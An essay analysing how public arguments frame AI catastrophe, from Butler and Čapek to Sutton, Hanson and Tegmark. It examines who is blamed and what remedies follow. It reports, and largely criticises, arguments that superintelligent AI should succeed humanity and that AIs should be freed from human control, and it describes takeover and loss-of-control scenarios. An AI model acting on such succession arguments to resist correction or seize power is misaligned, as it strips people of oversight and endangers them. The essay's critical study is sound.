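# AI catastrophe as species suicide or as alien invasion: how public arguments assign blame, urgency and remedy

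## What a framing does, and three kinds of responsibility

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI), and many who study it or campaign against it, warn that it could end humanity. They usually fear that a few companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at practically every intellectual task, and that humans will then be unable to correct or stop it. The systems would go on pursuing whatever aims they have, and humans would either die or live on in a world they no longer run. Critics reply that the danger is remote or mostly hype. Hardly anyone in this public argument uses neutral language. One speaker says that humanity is racing to kill itself, another that alien minds are arriving, and another that some fool is summoning a demon.

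Communication scholars call a choice of this kind a framing. According to Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), a speaker frames a situation by selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable than the rest. Entman listed four things a speaker can do with a frame: name the problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In Entman's example, American reporters during the cold war treated foreign civil wars as a problem, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels' atheistic aggression, and offered US support for the other side as the remedy.

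A speaker need not do all four, and Entman thought that what a framing leaves out could matter as much as what it includes. Before the 1991 war with Iraq, the debate among US politicians and in news reports was about whether to go to war at once or to impose sanctions and probably go to war later. It left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so negotiation had little chance of influencing policy.

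Entman also borrowed an experiment from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened to kill 600. One programme had a certain outcome and the other was a gamble. When the certain outcome was described as 200 people living, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when it was described as 400 people dying. Those two descriptions are logically equivalent. Framings of AI catastrophe differ in more than wording, because anyone who calls AI an alien adds a claim about what sort of mind it has, which a listener may reject. Entman was also clear that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anybody, which is why researchers run experiments on metaphors.

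### Who caused it, who is to blame, who must act

Most framings of AI catastrophe imply that somebody is responsible, but "responsible" has at least three senses, and speakers slip between them. The difference is easier to see in a disaster that nobody disputes happened. On 19 May 2020, after days of heavy rain, the Edenville Dam in Michigan failed. The water caused the Sanford Dam downstream to fail too, and thousands of people had to leave their homes.

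Causal responsibility means having brought about an outcome, whether or not one is to blame for it. The collapse of the Edenville dam had several causes. *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022) traced it to loose sand that the builders had left in the embankment in the 1920s, against the specifications, and to a lake about three feet higher than it had ever been. So much rain ran off the ground that a fairly ordinary storm produced a rare flood. Engineers had analysed the stability of the embankments at only two places, neither on the stretch that broke.

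Blame is backward-looking moral responsibility, borne by people or organisations, for a harm done or a risk imposed. Opinions differed on who was to blame for Edenville. France and colleagues called the failures foreseeable and preventable but did not blame any one person or organisation. They thought each party had acted "rationally" given its own incentives, with a result that was bad for all of them. People who describe AI development as a race often say something similar about the companies in it. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, did assign blame. In the State of Michigan's *Federal court orders $119 million judgment against former Edenville Dam owner operator* (2023), Nessel held the former owner, Lee Mueller, and Mueller's business responsible for the disaster. The $119 million was for damage to fisheries and mussels. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Judge: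 Former Edenville Dam Owner Liable for $119 Million in Damages*, it came in a default judgment, which a court enters when a defendant fails to defend the case. The ruling therefore did not settle the moral argument. White's *Judge signs $120 million order against former owner of failed Michigan dam* reported that property owners were also suing the state, accusing its regulators of contributing to the disaster, partly by setting higher water levels in the lake.

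Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to prevent a harm or put it right, and it may fall on people who did nothing wrong. County officials approved a special property charge of more than $200 million to rebuild the dams and restore the lakes, and about 8,000 owners would have to pay towards it (Michigan Public, 2024). The charge did not rest on any claim that the homeowners had broken the dam. Some of them sued and lost. *Michigan Supreme Court says some Midland and Gladwin homeowners will partially pay* (Michigan Public, 2025) reported that the state's highest court declined to take up their case. By November 2026 the lakes were refilling, according to Samilton's *Region recovering as lakes on Tittabawassee refill after Edenville Dam disaster* (2026).

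The philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) disagree about what, other than guilt, gives someone such a duty. Some assign the duty to whoever caused the harm, others to whoever is most capable of preventing it. The difference matters in practice for AI because a government may have built no AI and still be the only body able to stop the builders.

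AI catastrophe also differs from Edenville in that it hasn't happened, but people can still be to blame for risking it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that a person can be at fault even if, only by luck, they cause no harm. A drunk driver who gets home safely is still at fault, and a company that risked other people's lives might be too, even if nobody was hurt.

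### One event in five framings

In the suicide framing, humanity destroys itself because rival companies and countries keep racing towards superintelligence even though they can see where the race leads. In the replacement framing, humans build their own successor, hand over first their work and then their decisions, and find that they are no longer needed. In the alien framing, a mind, species or civilisation confronts humans from outside, and it is stronger than they are and hard to understand. In the demon framing, someone summons a power, wrongly confident that they can command it. In the recklessness framing, a few companies endanger everyone else without asking permission.

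Here are Entman's four functions for each. Real speakers mix the framings and would quarrel with some of the cells.

| Framing | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Humanity is killing itself | Rivals who each fear to stop first | Shared folly | An agreement among the rivals to stop |
| Replacement | Humans are making themselves unnecessary | Builders who want a successor, or drift into making one | Betrayal of future people; progress, for those who welcome the successor | Build tools and leave the successor unbuilt |
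| Alien | A stronger and unreadable mind confronts humanity | The AI itself, with its foreign aims | Often none: the alien is a danger more than a wrongdoer | Unite, defend, learn to understand it |
| Demon | A power has escaped its summoner | The summoner's overconfidence | Hubris | Do not summon it, or prove the restraints first |
| Recklessness | A few companies endanger everyone without consent | Company leaders chasing profit or first place | Wrongdoing against the rest of humanity | Laws, liability, bans |

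In every row, companies build superintelligence and lose control of it, and humans die or lose their place. But the culprit may be everybody, the makers of a successor, the machine, one overconfident summoner, or a handful of firms. A listener could therefore accept all these facts and still not know whom to blame.

The alien row differs from the others because it leaves out the builders. Esbrí-Blasco, in *Metaphorical conceptualization of AI in digital discourse*, examined blog posts from 2017 to 2024 and divided the picture of AI as an alien invader into intrusion, dominance, unknown motives and a threat to human existence. All four describe the invader or its victims. Esbrí-Blasco also cites Johnson and Verdicchio, who argued in 2017 that talk of autonomous AI produces a "sociotechnical blindness", in which people lose sight of the humans who make the systems.

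The same gap appears in *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of steps. Five of the chains, from four speakers, rest on the idea that AI minds are alien. They start with a superintelligent AI whose thinking may be beyond human imagination, move to humans failing to recognise or predict it, and end with it dominating humanity. None of the steps involves anyone building the AI. The alien framing does, however, draw attention to the possibility that even careful, well-meaning people might fail to understand what they had made, which the recklessness framing can leave out.

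The suicide framing has a different problem. In a suicide, the person who acts is also the person who dies, but the "we" in "We are destroying ourselves" includes the engineers who train the systems, the governments that let them, and billions of people who have no part in it, most of whom, critics object, never consented. The sentence leaves unclear whether each of these people is at fault or only humanity as a whole.

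Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What 'We'?*, asks the same question of writers on climate change and poverty, and argues that they move too easily from joint causation to joint responsibility. If one person had caused the harm, we would also ask whether she intended or foresaw it, or was negligent or reckless about it. Those questions have no obvious answer when millions of people each contribute a little.

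Claims about what "we" must do have a similar problem. Suppose three friends find a broken-down car that will move only if all three push, but two of them dislike the driver and refuse to help. It would be good if all three pushed, but it doesn't follow that the third should push alone. Lawford-Smith doesn't think the group itself can have the duty either, unless it has common goals and a procedure for assigning roles. Humanity as a whole has no such procedure. Lawford-Smith instead recommends becoming readier to coordinate with others, or forming groups that can act.

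*Abilities and obligations* argues that a large unorganised group such as humanity can have abilities but not obligations. If that is right, "we could stop" may be true, but "we must stop" is not an instruction to anyone in particular.

Other philosophers spread responsibility more widely. Karl Jaspers, writing about German guilt, held that anyone who fails to do what they can to prevent a wrong shares in the guilt for it. Most of the writers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excuse group members who openly fight what their group is doing. Juha Raikka is stricter, and excuses dissenters only if they can avoid supporting the system they oppose. It is unclear whether this standard would excuse a campaigner against AI who pays for a chatbot.

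### Fifty-five comparisons, and what they do to law

Speakers have far more than five descriptions to choose from. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, collected 55 and listed the issues each one emphasises to policymakers. They describe what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works, how humans relate to it, what people use it for, or what side effects it has.

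Maas's catalogue of descriptions of AI includes the alien, which it associates with inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception. It lists the demon with "god-like AI" under supernatural entities, as a force beyond human understanding or control. Describing AI as a successor raises questions about the long run of history and the ethics of a world after humans, while the related phrase "mind children" suggests that AI's makers have parental duties. The catalogue also includes a description used by sceptics, AI as a trick, which suggests that hype conceals social problems. Suicide and recklessness are missing, presumably because they describe people rather than AI.

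According to Maas, such comparisons affect what engineers try to build, which academic fields study the results, which issues politicians take up, which policies look natural, and how judges apply the law. For example, the US military for over a decade treated the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. That choice of words expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

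How a court describes a chatbot can affect whether the company behind it is liable for what it produces. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what their users post. A company may get some of that protection if a court likens its chatbot to a search engine, but may be liable if the court decides that the same chatbot creates content of its own. Similarly, international lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals, with very different consequences for whether the weapons are legal.

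Metaphors have limited influence. Maas mentions an experiment in which metaphors for crime shifted people's preferences between policies without overturning the majority. Maas also thinks that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a warning from the researcher Melanie Mitchell that talk of "alien intelligence" can mislead the public and even scientists.

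The choice among descriptions is also still open. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), people widely perceive generative AI as humanlike but agree little on what it is, and people with less power have more room to contest a frame while it is unsettled. That room shrinks once legislators write a term into law. Maas gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty, whose drafters did not anticipate a later Soviet system that could position nuclear weapons in space without technically putting them in orbit.

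## Machine successors and nuclear self-destruction, 1863 to 1982

The replacement framing dates back to at least 13 June 1863, when *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by a young Englishman, Samuel Butler, under the pen name "Cellarius". Butler applied evolution to machinery. He wrote that plants had developed from minerals, animals had come after plants, and now a "mechanical kingdom" was growing up, from the lever and the pulley to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*. People often debated what creature would succeed humans as master of the earth, and Butler answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" by giving machines more power every day and a capacity for self-regulation that would do for them what intellect had done for humans.

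Butler described a future that would be comfortable for humans at first. Machines would keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs, and would treat them kindly, because machines would need people to build, feed and repair them. This would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and Butler pointed out that some machines were already making others. Butler expected the change to take ages, yet called for immediate war to the death against every machine, because more people each day were spending their lives tending machines. Butler replied to the objection that destroying them all was impossible by saying that this only proved that humans were already slaves.

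That reply is weak because it lets Butler win either way. People can depend on something without serving it, as farmers depend on rain. Butler was also at least half joking. In the letter, he looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines" and treats the lump under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a vestigial organ. He reused the letter in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Osborne writes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* that Darwin took offence.

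In Butler's account, humans bear the causal responsibility because they build their successors, and the machines are never accused of doing anything wrong. Yet he calls for war against the machines and doesn't propose even a law against engineers. Whether or not Butler was joking, the replacement framing has kept this awkward mismatch between responsibility and remedy.

### Sharing out the guilt in *R.U.R.*

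In *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, a company on an island manufactures robots, artificial workers made of flesh rather than metal. The word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour, as Jordan explains in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*. The robots revolt and set out to exterminate humanity. By the second act they have surrounded the managers' house, and the people inside are arguing about who is to blame for the revolt.

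Dr Gall, one of the company's scientists, blames European politicians, who turned robots into soldiers. Alquist, a builder, answers that the crime was making robots at all, and that humanity is about to die for the sake of the shareholders' profits. Domin, who runs the company, says he never cared about dividends and wanted to free people from drudgery. Alquist then blames science, technology, Domin, himself and "all of us". Hallemeier, another manager, says nobody is to blame, because the robots simply changed. Gall then confesses that he secretly altered their character, knowing it might be dangerous. Domin's wife Helena says she begged Gall to do it, because she hoped that robots who were more like people would hate people less.

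Busman, who keeps the accounts, calculates that Gall altered only a few hundred robots, about one in a million, so the alteration can hardly explain a worldwide revolt. He thinks the cause was the number of robots, and the company made so many because customers everywhere ordered them. The managers imagined they controlled production, but each greedy little order "added its own pebble to the avalanche". He also remarks that people look for someone to blame because it consoles them.

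This is the most modern speech in the play, and Čapek gives the audience reasons to doubt it. Radius, who leads the revolt, is one of the robots that Gall altered, and a few such robots could be enough to lead a revolt. The managers also went beyond what the market demanded. After the first news of the revolt, Domin still planned to open a factory in every country and train each nation's robots to hate all the others, so that they would never unite again.

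The robots defend themselves too. When Alquist, by now the last human alive, asks why they killed everyone, they answer that people gave them weapons, that they wanted to be like people, and that according to the history books being like people means killing and dominating. The robots are pursuing their own aims, which they learned from their makers.

Čapek told a London magazine that the product of the human brain had "escaped the control of human hands". He said that of the two inventors of the robots in his play *R.U.R.*, old Rossum wanted to prove God unnecessary, while young Rossum only wanted to manufacture. The literary journal Blackbird (2022), introducing a reprint, interpreted the play partly as a story of how the profit motive ends humanity. But humans have already stopped having children before the robots take up arms, and Helena blames this on the number of robots. She burns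 the only instructions for making them to put an end to the factory, which destroys the one thing the managers could have traded for their lives.

### Wiener's literal-minded magic

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) took Butler's forecast seriously. He argued that a machine could produce things its designer hadn't put in, although most people assumed otherwise. His example was a program for playing draughts that learned from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed it. He warned that humans might understand such a machine too late to stop it, because it works so much faster than they do.

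Wiener explained the danger with old stories about magic. In Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a lazy boy enchants a broom to fetch water, but doesn't know the words to stop it and nearly drowns before his master comes home. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200. The money arrives as a consolation payment from the factory where his son has just died in the machinery. Wiener thought the magic in these tales grants what people literally ask for, even when they meant something else.

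He expected the same of learning machines. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody would buy. A machine that learned strategy from war games might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. People who start a machine they can't interrupt should therefore be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

In Wiener's stories of the enchanted broom and the monkey's paw, the magic has no malice, and blame falls on whoever asked carelessly or started something they couldn't stop. But in another story he used, from the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a sealed jar and releases a genie that has vowed to kill whoever frees it. The fisherman hasn't wished for anything, and the genie has a plan of its own. He survives only by tricking it back into the jar. The genie resembles the demon that the entrepreneur Elon Musk brought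 into the argument about AI in 2014.

Wiener also compared machines to slaves. He argued that owners want a slave to be intelligent and obedient, but a slave can't be completely both, and a clever Greek slave must often have ended up directing his Roman master. So Wiener was warning both about machines that do exactly what people tell them and about machines that don't. He didn't distinguish the two warnings, though the distinction affects blame, because the fault can lie entirely in the wish only if the machine is obedient.

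Even then, blaming the wish can excuse someone else. In Wiener's retelling of "The Monkey's Paw", the factory whose machinery killed the son pays the £200 his father wished for, but admits no responsibility. A reader who concludes that the father should have wished more carefully overlooks the factory's part in the death.

Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), was harsher about motives. He revived the word "sorcery" for the sin of using automation for personal profit or to let loose nuclear war. He also described "gadget worshipers", people who are impatient with human unreliability and delighted to find a subordinate that, like the robots in Čapek's play, never talks back. As a remedy, he mostly recommended vigilance. He wanted people to check a machine's progress before it reached its goal, and he would have hated to ride in a self-steering car without a handle for taking over. He thought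 failsafe devices helped only against dangers that somebody had already recognised, and he doubted that anyone would recognise a remote threat of human extermination in time without a very careful study of society. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called the danger essentially "intellectual laziness". He never proposed banning learning machines, and thought it legitimate to study how to make them.

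### Suicide and omnicide

The language of collective self-destruction came from nuclear weapons, but Torres (2023), in *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, found that almost nobody connected the atomic bomb with human extinction before 1954. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that humans must acquire some common sense or "all perish", but the worst case he then described was a world of small farming communities. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was about 15 megatons, more than double the roughly six that physicists had expected. Fallout covered a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew later died. Scientists found traces of the fallout around the world. Within months Russell was warning of "universal death".

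Early in 1955 Russell wrote to Albert Einstein to suggest a joint statement on "the universal suicidal folly of a thermonuclear war". Eleven scientists, including Russell and Einstein, signed *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which Russell presented in London that July. They asked whether people would "put an end to the human race" or renounce war.

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto uses the word "we" with care. Its signatories promised to say nothing that would appeal to one side of the cold war more than the other, and they blamed neither. Two of them still insisted on footnotes. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie qualified the statements on renouncing war and limiting national sovereignty, and the geneticist Hermann Muller wanted any disarmament to be balanced. The signatories also wrote that "mankind" feels vague, and that people hardly grasp that the danger is to themselves,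 their children and their grandchildren.

Their remedy was to give up war altogether. They thought a ban on hydrogen bombs would calm both sides but wouldn't outlast the start of a war, because a side that built the bombs would defeat one that didn't. They placed the duty to end war on the world's governments, to whom they addressed their closing resolution, rather than on humanity at large. Governments did not give up war, but the manifesto led to a conference of scientists at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, according to *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, a history by Pugwash, the organisation that grew out of the conference.

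The physicist Max Tegmark now calls the competition to build superintelligence a "suicide race". It is unclear whether anyone had already applied that exact phrase to nuclear weapons, but the ideas of an arms race and of collective suicide were certainly both current by 1955. In a February 1950 broadcast, transcribed in RallyPoint's *On February 12, 1950, Albert Einstein warned against the nuclear arms race*, Einstein called seeking security through national armament a "disastrous illusion". The nearest early wording is Russell's "suicidal folly", though Russell meant the war and not the race towards it.

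Russell later compared the cold war to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards disaster and the first to swerve loses. A driver who is sure that the other will keep going does better to swerve, because losing face is better than dying, so it makes sense to ask one side to stop first. In the manifesto's account of wartime, however, a side that holds back alone loses the war, so both sides have to agree to stop.

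"Omnicide" assigns blame differently from "suicide". The theatre critic Kenneth Tynan proposed the word in 1959 for a new crime, "the murder of everyone". The philosopher John Somerville popularised it in the 1980s, and the Los Angeles Times article *Octogenarian Coined 'Omnicide' During Lifelong Push for Peace* credited him with inventing it. Torres quotes one of Somerville's definitions, "the annihilation of all human beings by some human beings". The killers die too, but most of the dead have killed nobody, so the word doesn't blame everyone as "we are destroying ourselves" does.

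Somerville also objected to the word "war", because most people had always survived wars. He trusted no government, including his own, and thought voters should end the career of any politician who supported nuclear weapons. Since any use of the weapons would ruin everyone, he wanted the United States to disarm even if the Soviet Union refused, just as a sensible driver in a game of chicken would swerve even if the other driver did not. He had little success. In 1984 he led a petition asking President Reagan to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Eighteen members of Congress signed it, but Reagan refused.

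In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), first published as three essays in *The New Yorker*, the American writer Jonathan Schell added another group of victims, the future generations who would never be born if humanity exterminated itself. Schell traced the danger to the nation-state, a broader target than the politicians Somerville blamed and much harder to put on trial.

All these writers may have been wrong about extinction. Torres reports that, according to the most recent studies, even an all-out nuclear war would leave survivors. He suspects that people who warn of extinction by AI are repeating the mistake, though he grants that past false alarms don't prove the next one false. The comparison is a fair warning against confident prophecy, but it is less helpful about how extinction could happen, because a superintelligence, unlike fallout, might search for survivors if it had a reason to.

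### A second candidate for blame

A bomb has no aims. Someone has to order its launch, and if it goes off by accident, someone built or maintained it badly. Only humans can therefore be blamed for Tynan's murder of everyone. The enchanted broom changes little, because it has no aims beyond what the apprentice asked for. Čapek's robots, however, issue a declaration, choose their victims and give their reasons, and few people in the audience would blame Domin alone for what Radius ordered. A machine that pursued aims nobody had asked for would be a candidate for blame alongside humans, or at least look like one.

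Blaming a machine doesn't absolve the people who put it in charge, but Wiener expected people to act as if it did. He suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union were both toying with the idea of letting learning machines decide when to press the nuclear button. He thought machines appealed to people partly because they offered a way to pass on responsibility for a terrible decision, which people had always found ways to do. Castaways draw lots to decide whom to eat first, firing squads get a few blank cartridges among the live ones, and Adolf Eichmann, on trial for his part in the Holocaust, blamed his superiors. Wiener wrote that the official who pushes the button in the next atomic war will soothe his conscience in the same way.

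## Building our own replacement: from hope to accusation, 1988 to 2026

Samuel Butler wrote that humans were creating their own successors and called, perhaps in jest, for war on the machines. A century and a quarter later, Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made much the same forecast in *Mind Children* (1988) and was delighted by it. He argued that humans depend on culture as well as genes, and that more and more of this culture is stored outside their bodies, in libraries and computers. People are still needed to maintain it, but machines do more of that work every year. Once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, he thought, they will pass culture from one generation of machines to the next without us. Moravec called this a "genetic takeover" and expected it to make human DNA obsolete.

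Moravec compared the machines of the 1980s to newborns, needing constant parental attention but expected to grow as complex as humans within a century. The Social Science Research Council's description of the book promises a "wonderful postbiological future", not a warning of a robot takeover. Part of the appeal was personal, since people pass their genes on to their children but much of what they have learned dies with them. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of the book, Leithauser remarked that other popular science books of the time were recording the loss of species while Moravec looked forward to new ones. Yet Moravec also described the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

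### Joy's refusal and de Garis's war

In the autumn of 1998 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him predict that humans would become robots or merge with them. Joy (2000) recalled in *Why the future doesn't need us* that Kurzweil then gave him part of a forthcoming book. The passage that troubled Joy most turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's.

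Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decided better, until nobody could understand the decisions that kept society running. Humans would not have handed over power deliberately, and the machines would not have seized it, but it would be too late to switch them off, because doing so "would amount to suicide". Campaigners today usually apply that word to building the machines.

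Joy also quoted a later, much less comforting book by Moravec. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people couldn't afford to live. But he thought governments could tax the robot industries to keep humans in comfort, perhaps for a long while.

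Joy gave two reasons for refusing the role of parent. After a career spent struggling to make software reliable, he thought engineers overestimate their ability to design things. He also doubted that people who copied themselves into machines would still be human, and wrote that the robots would "in no sense be our children". He didn't argue this second point at length, but Moravec's optimism depends on the robots being our children, since many parents are glad to think their children will outlive them but few would feel the same about being replaced by strangers.

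As a remedy, Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up certain lines of research in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology. His model was the US decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to an international convention in 1972. He admitted that the newer technologies would be harder to give up because companies were developing them for profit, and inspectors would have to intrude on private business on an unprecedented scale. He blamed the danger on "our habits, our desires, our economic system" and a competitive need to know, rather than on anyone in particular. But he felt a personal, forward-looking responsibility for his own work, and wrote that he would be obliged to stop if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous. He thought the matter urgent because computers powerful enough to build our replacement might exist by 2030.

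In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis imagined humans going to war over whether to build machines far more intelligent than themselves. He was directing a project in Xiamen, China, to build an artificial brain, and he expected later machines, which he called "artilects", to have trillions of trillions of times the mental capacity of humans. People he called Cosmists would want to build artilects, almost as a religion, and would see humanity as a stepping stone to something higher. Their opponents, the Terrans, would decide to kill a few million Cosmists before the artilects existed rather than lose the whole species. The Cosmists would see this coming and arm themselves. In the resulting war, humans would kill billions of people late this century.

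De Garis got the figure of billions by extending a curve through the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars, which is far too little evidence. The Terrans' grievance deserves more attention. They accuse the Cosmists of selfishness, because anyone who builds a machine that could exterminate humanity endangers people who refused to take that risk. De Garis counted his own project among those creating the problem and confessed that artilects both awed and horrified him.

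### Sutton's four steps

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award and pioneered reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, later defended Moravec's hope. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a talk Sutton gave at a University of Toronto event in 2023. Sutton thought it arrogant to assume that human goals were the best ones. He said that powerful AIs might become our "successors" and that humans shouldn't resist this. He also said that keeping such AIs as slaves would be wrong, and suggested that people might come to regard some AIs as citizens rather than tools. Several US states have since moved to rule out legal personhood for AI.

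Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who shared the stage, agreed with much of this but disliked the picture of intelligence as a struggle for dominance. He said history has almost no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That claim is hard to reconcile with the many species humans have wiped out. Humans often did so unintentionally, by taking the animals' land, but Moravec's marsupials suffered from the same kind of carelessness.

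In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans enhanced by AI. He reasoned that no government or organisation can impose on humanity a single view of how to run the world. He also expected researchers to work out eventually how intelligence works, and not to stop at the human level. Over time, he said, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

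The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, accepted all four steps, but the first doesn't show that nobody can stop superintelligence. Countries with no common view of the world still agreed to ban biological weapons, although the Soviet Union secretly broke the agreement. Sutton would have to show that no such agreement on superintelligence could hold, and he didn't try. An inevitable outcome also isn't necessarily good, as Sutton acknowledged when he told Patel that succession could go well or badly.

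Sutton argued separately that people should welcome succession. He asked them to take the point of view of the universe, which has gone from dust to stars, from planets to life, and now from living things that copy themselves to things that someone designs. *The future of AI*, the summary of another talk, recommended meeting this change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Pride is hard to reconcile with inevitability, because if succession would happen whatever anyone did, its builders deserve little credit for it, just as they deserve no blame.

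### What Larry Page is supposed to have said

In 2015 Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued about AI at a party in California's Napa Valley. According to Musk, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favours humans over other beings merely because they are human. Musk replied, according to *Business Insider* as quoted in Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), "Well, yes, I am pro-human".

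Musk says that other people heard the insult. Max Tegmark, among others, describes the argument in his book *Life 3.0*, which The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to build AI digital god* quotes. In Tegmark's account, Page accused Musk of speciesism more than once and worried that paranoia about AI would delay a digital utopia. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, also drawing on the book, adds that Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

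Musk's own version has more in it. In April 2026 he gave evidence in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the company he had co-founded, which he accused of betraying its charitable mission. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reported his claim that OpenAI exists because of the insult. Page has neither confirmed nor denied Musk's account in public, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Larry Page?*

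So the evidence for the insult is reasonable, though Tegmark now campaigns on Musk's side of this question. The evidence for the remark about extinction is much weaker, because it comes from Musk, who was suing OpenAI and wanted the jury to believe he had helped found it to protect humanity. A person can also think digital minds are the next stage of evolution without being content for everyone to die.

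### Heirs or strangers

The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University has developed the thought behind Page's insult into an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Humans make AIs and fill them with human language and culture, so AIs are our descendants, though they inherit from our minds and not our genes.
2. Descendants change. Even if nobody built another computer, people in the distant future would probably have values that we'd find strange, and far more power than we have.
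3. Hardly anyone thinks that this entitles people alive now to dictate what those future people may value.
4. So unless AIs differ from future humans in some way that matters, we have no right to dictate to them either.

Hanson concludes in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that we must free our artificial descendants to choose what they will become. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he attributes resistance to this idea partly to prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly to a fear of change that grows because we know so little about what future AIs will be like.

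The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this charge in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any intellectual task a human can. Carlsmith took Hanson's suspicion seriously because people who want to control the whole future have a bad record. But his shortest argument for worrying about AI is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He admitted that the logic is far from airtight.

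Carlsmith's concern is partly about power, although it first looks like exactly the prejudice Hanson has in mind. Carlsmith also remarked that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. The danger to chimpanzees has little to do with humans being strange and comes from humans having the power to take the forests and using it. Elsewhere in the series, Carlsmith distinguished having unusual values from violating other people's boundaries. A liberal society can live with someone who wants odd things, provided they don't kill or rob the neighbours to get them. AIs that killed everyone would differ from ordinary heirs in a way that clearly matters, so the fourth step of Hanson's argument fails.

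Hanson also addresses violence, suggesting that in a mild revolt AIs might take only their own freedom. Since AIs are easy to copy, competition would keep their wages near subsistence, and humans could live well on their other property. Moravec looked at a similar economy and expected robots to price humans out of existence. Much of the disagreement is over whether humans would keep their property once they could no longer defend it.

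Hanson's argument is stronger against people who rest their case on values alone. Some of them argue that an AI with values even slightly different from ours would make the future worthless by our standards. Carlsmith noticed that this reasoning also applies to other humans, whose values differ from ours too. Anyone who uses it should fear a powerful stranger nearly as much as such an AI, or explain why differences in values between humans are safer.

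Calling AIs our descendants is less reassuring than it seems. Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate them, or as something foreign and be horrified. Patel replied that Nazis were humans too, and that we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. It is also unclear who the parents are, since a few companies train these systems and most people alive will have had no more say in their values than in those of a stranger's children.

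### The accusation

On 12 November 2024 Tegmark told an audience in Lisbon that he was on "Team human". Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* reports that he named Sutton among a small minority who favour building AGI even at the risk of replacing humanity. He promised to fight for his one-year-old son's future even if "some digital eugenics dude" thought his own robots were more worthy. By calling succession eugenics, Tegmark accused its supporters of ranking lives by intelligence, much as Page had accused Musk of ranking them by species.

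Tegmark asked who in the audience wanted AI that would make humans economically obsolete and replace them, and no one raised a hand. De Garis used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build godlike machines despite the risk that the machines might wipe humanity out, and their answers split about evenly. Neither group was a representative sample, but the wording probably mattered. De Garis's question mentioned the prospect of godlike machines as well as the risk, while Tegmark's mentioned only humans becoming obsolete and being replaced. As a remedy, Tegmark wanted safety standards like those for medicines, and "tool AI" that solves particular problems, such as curing diseases, without becoming a rival.

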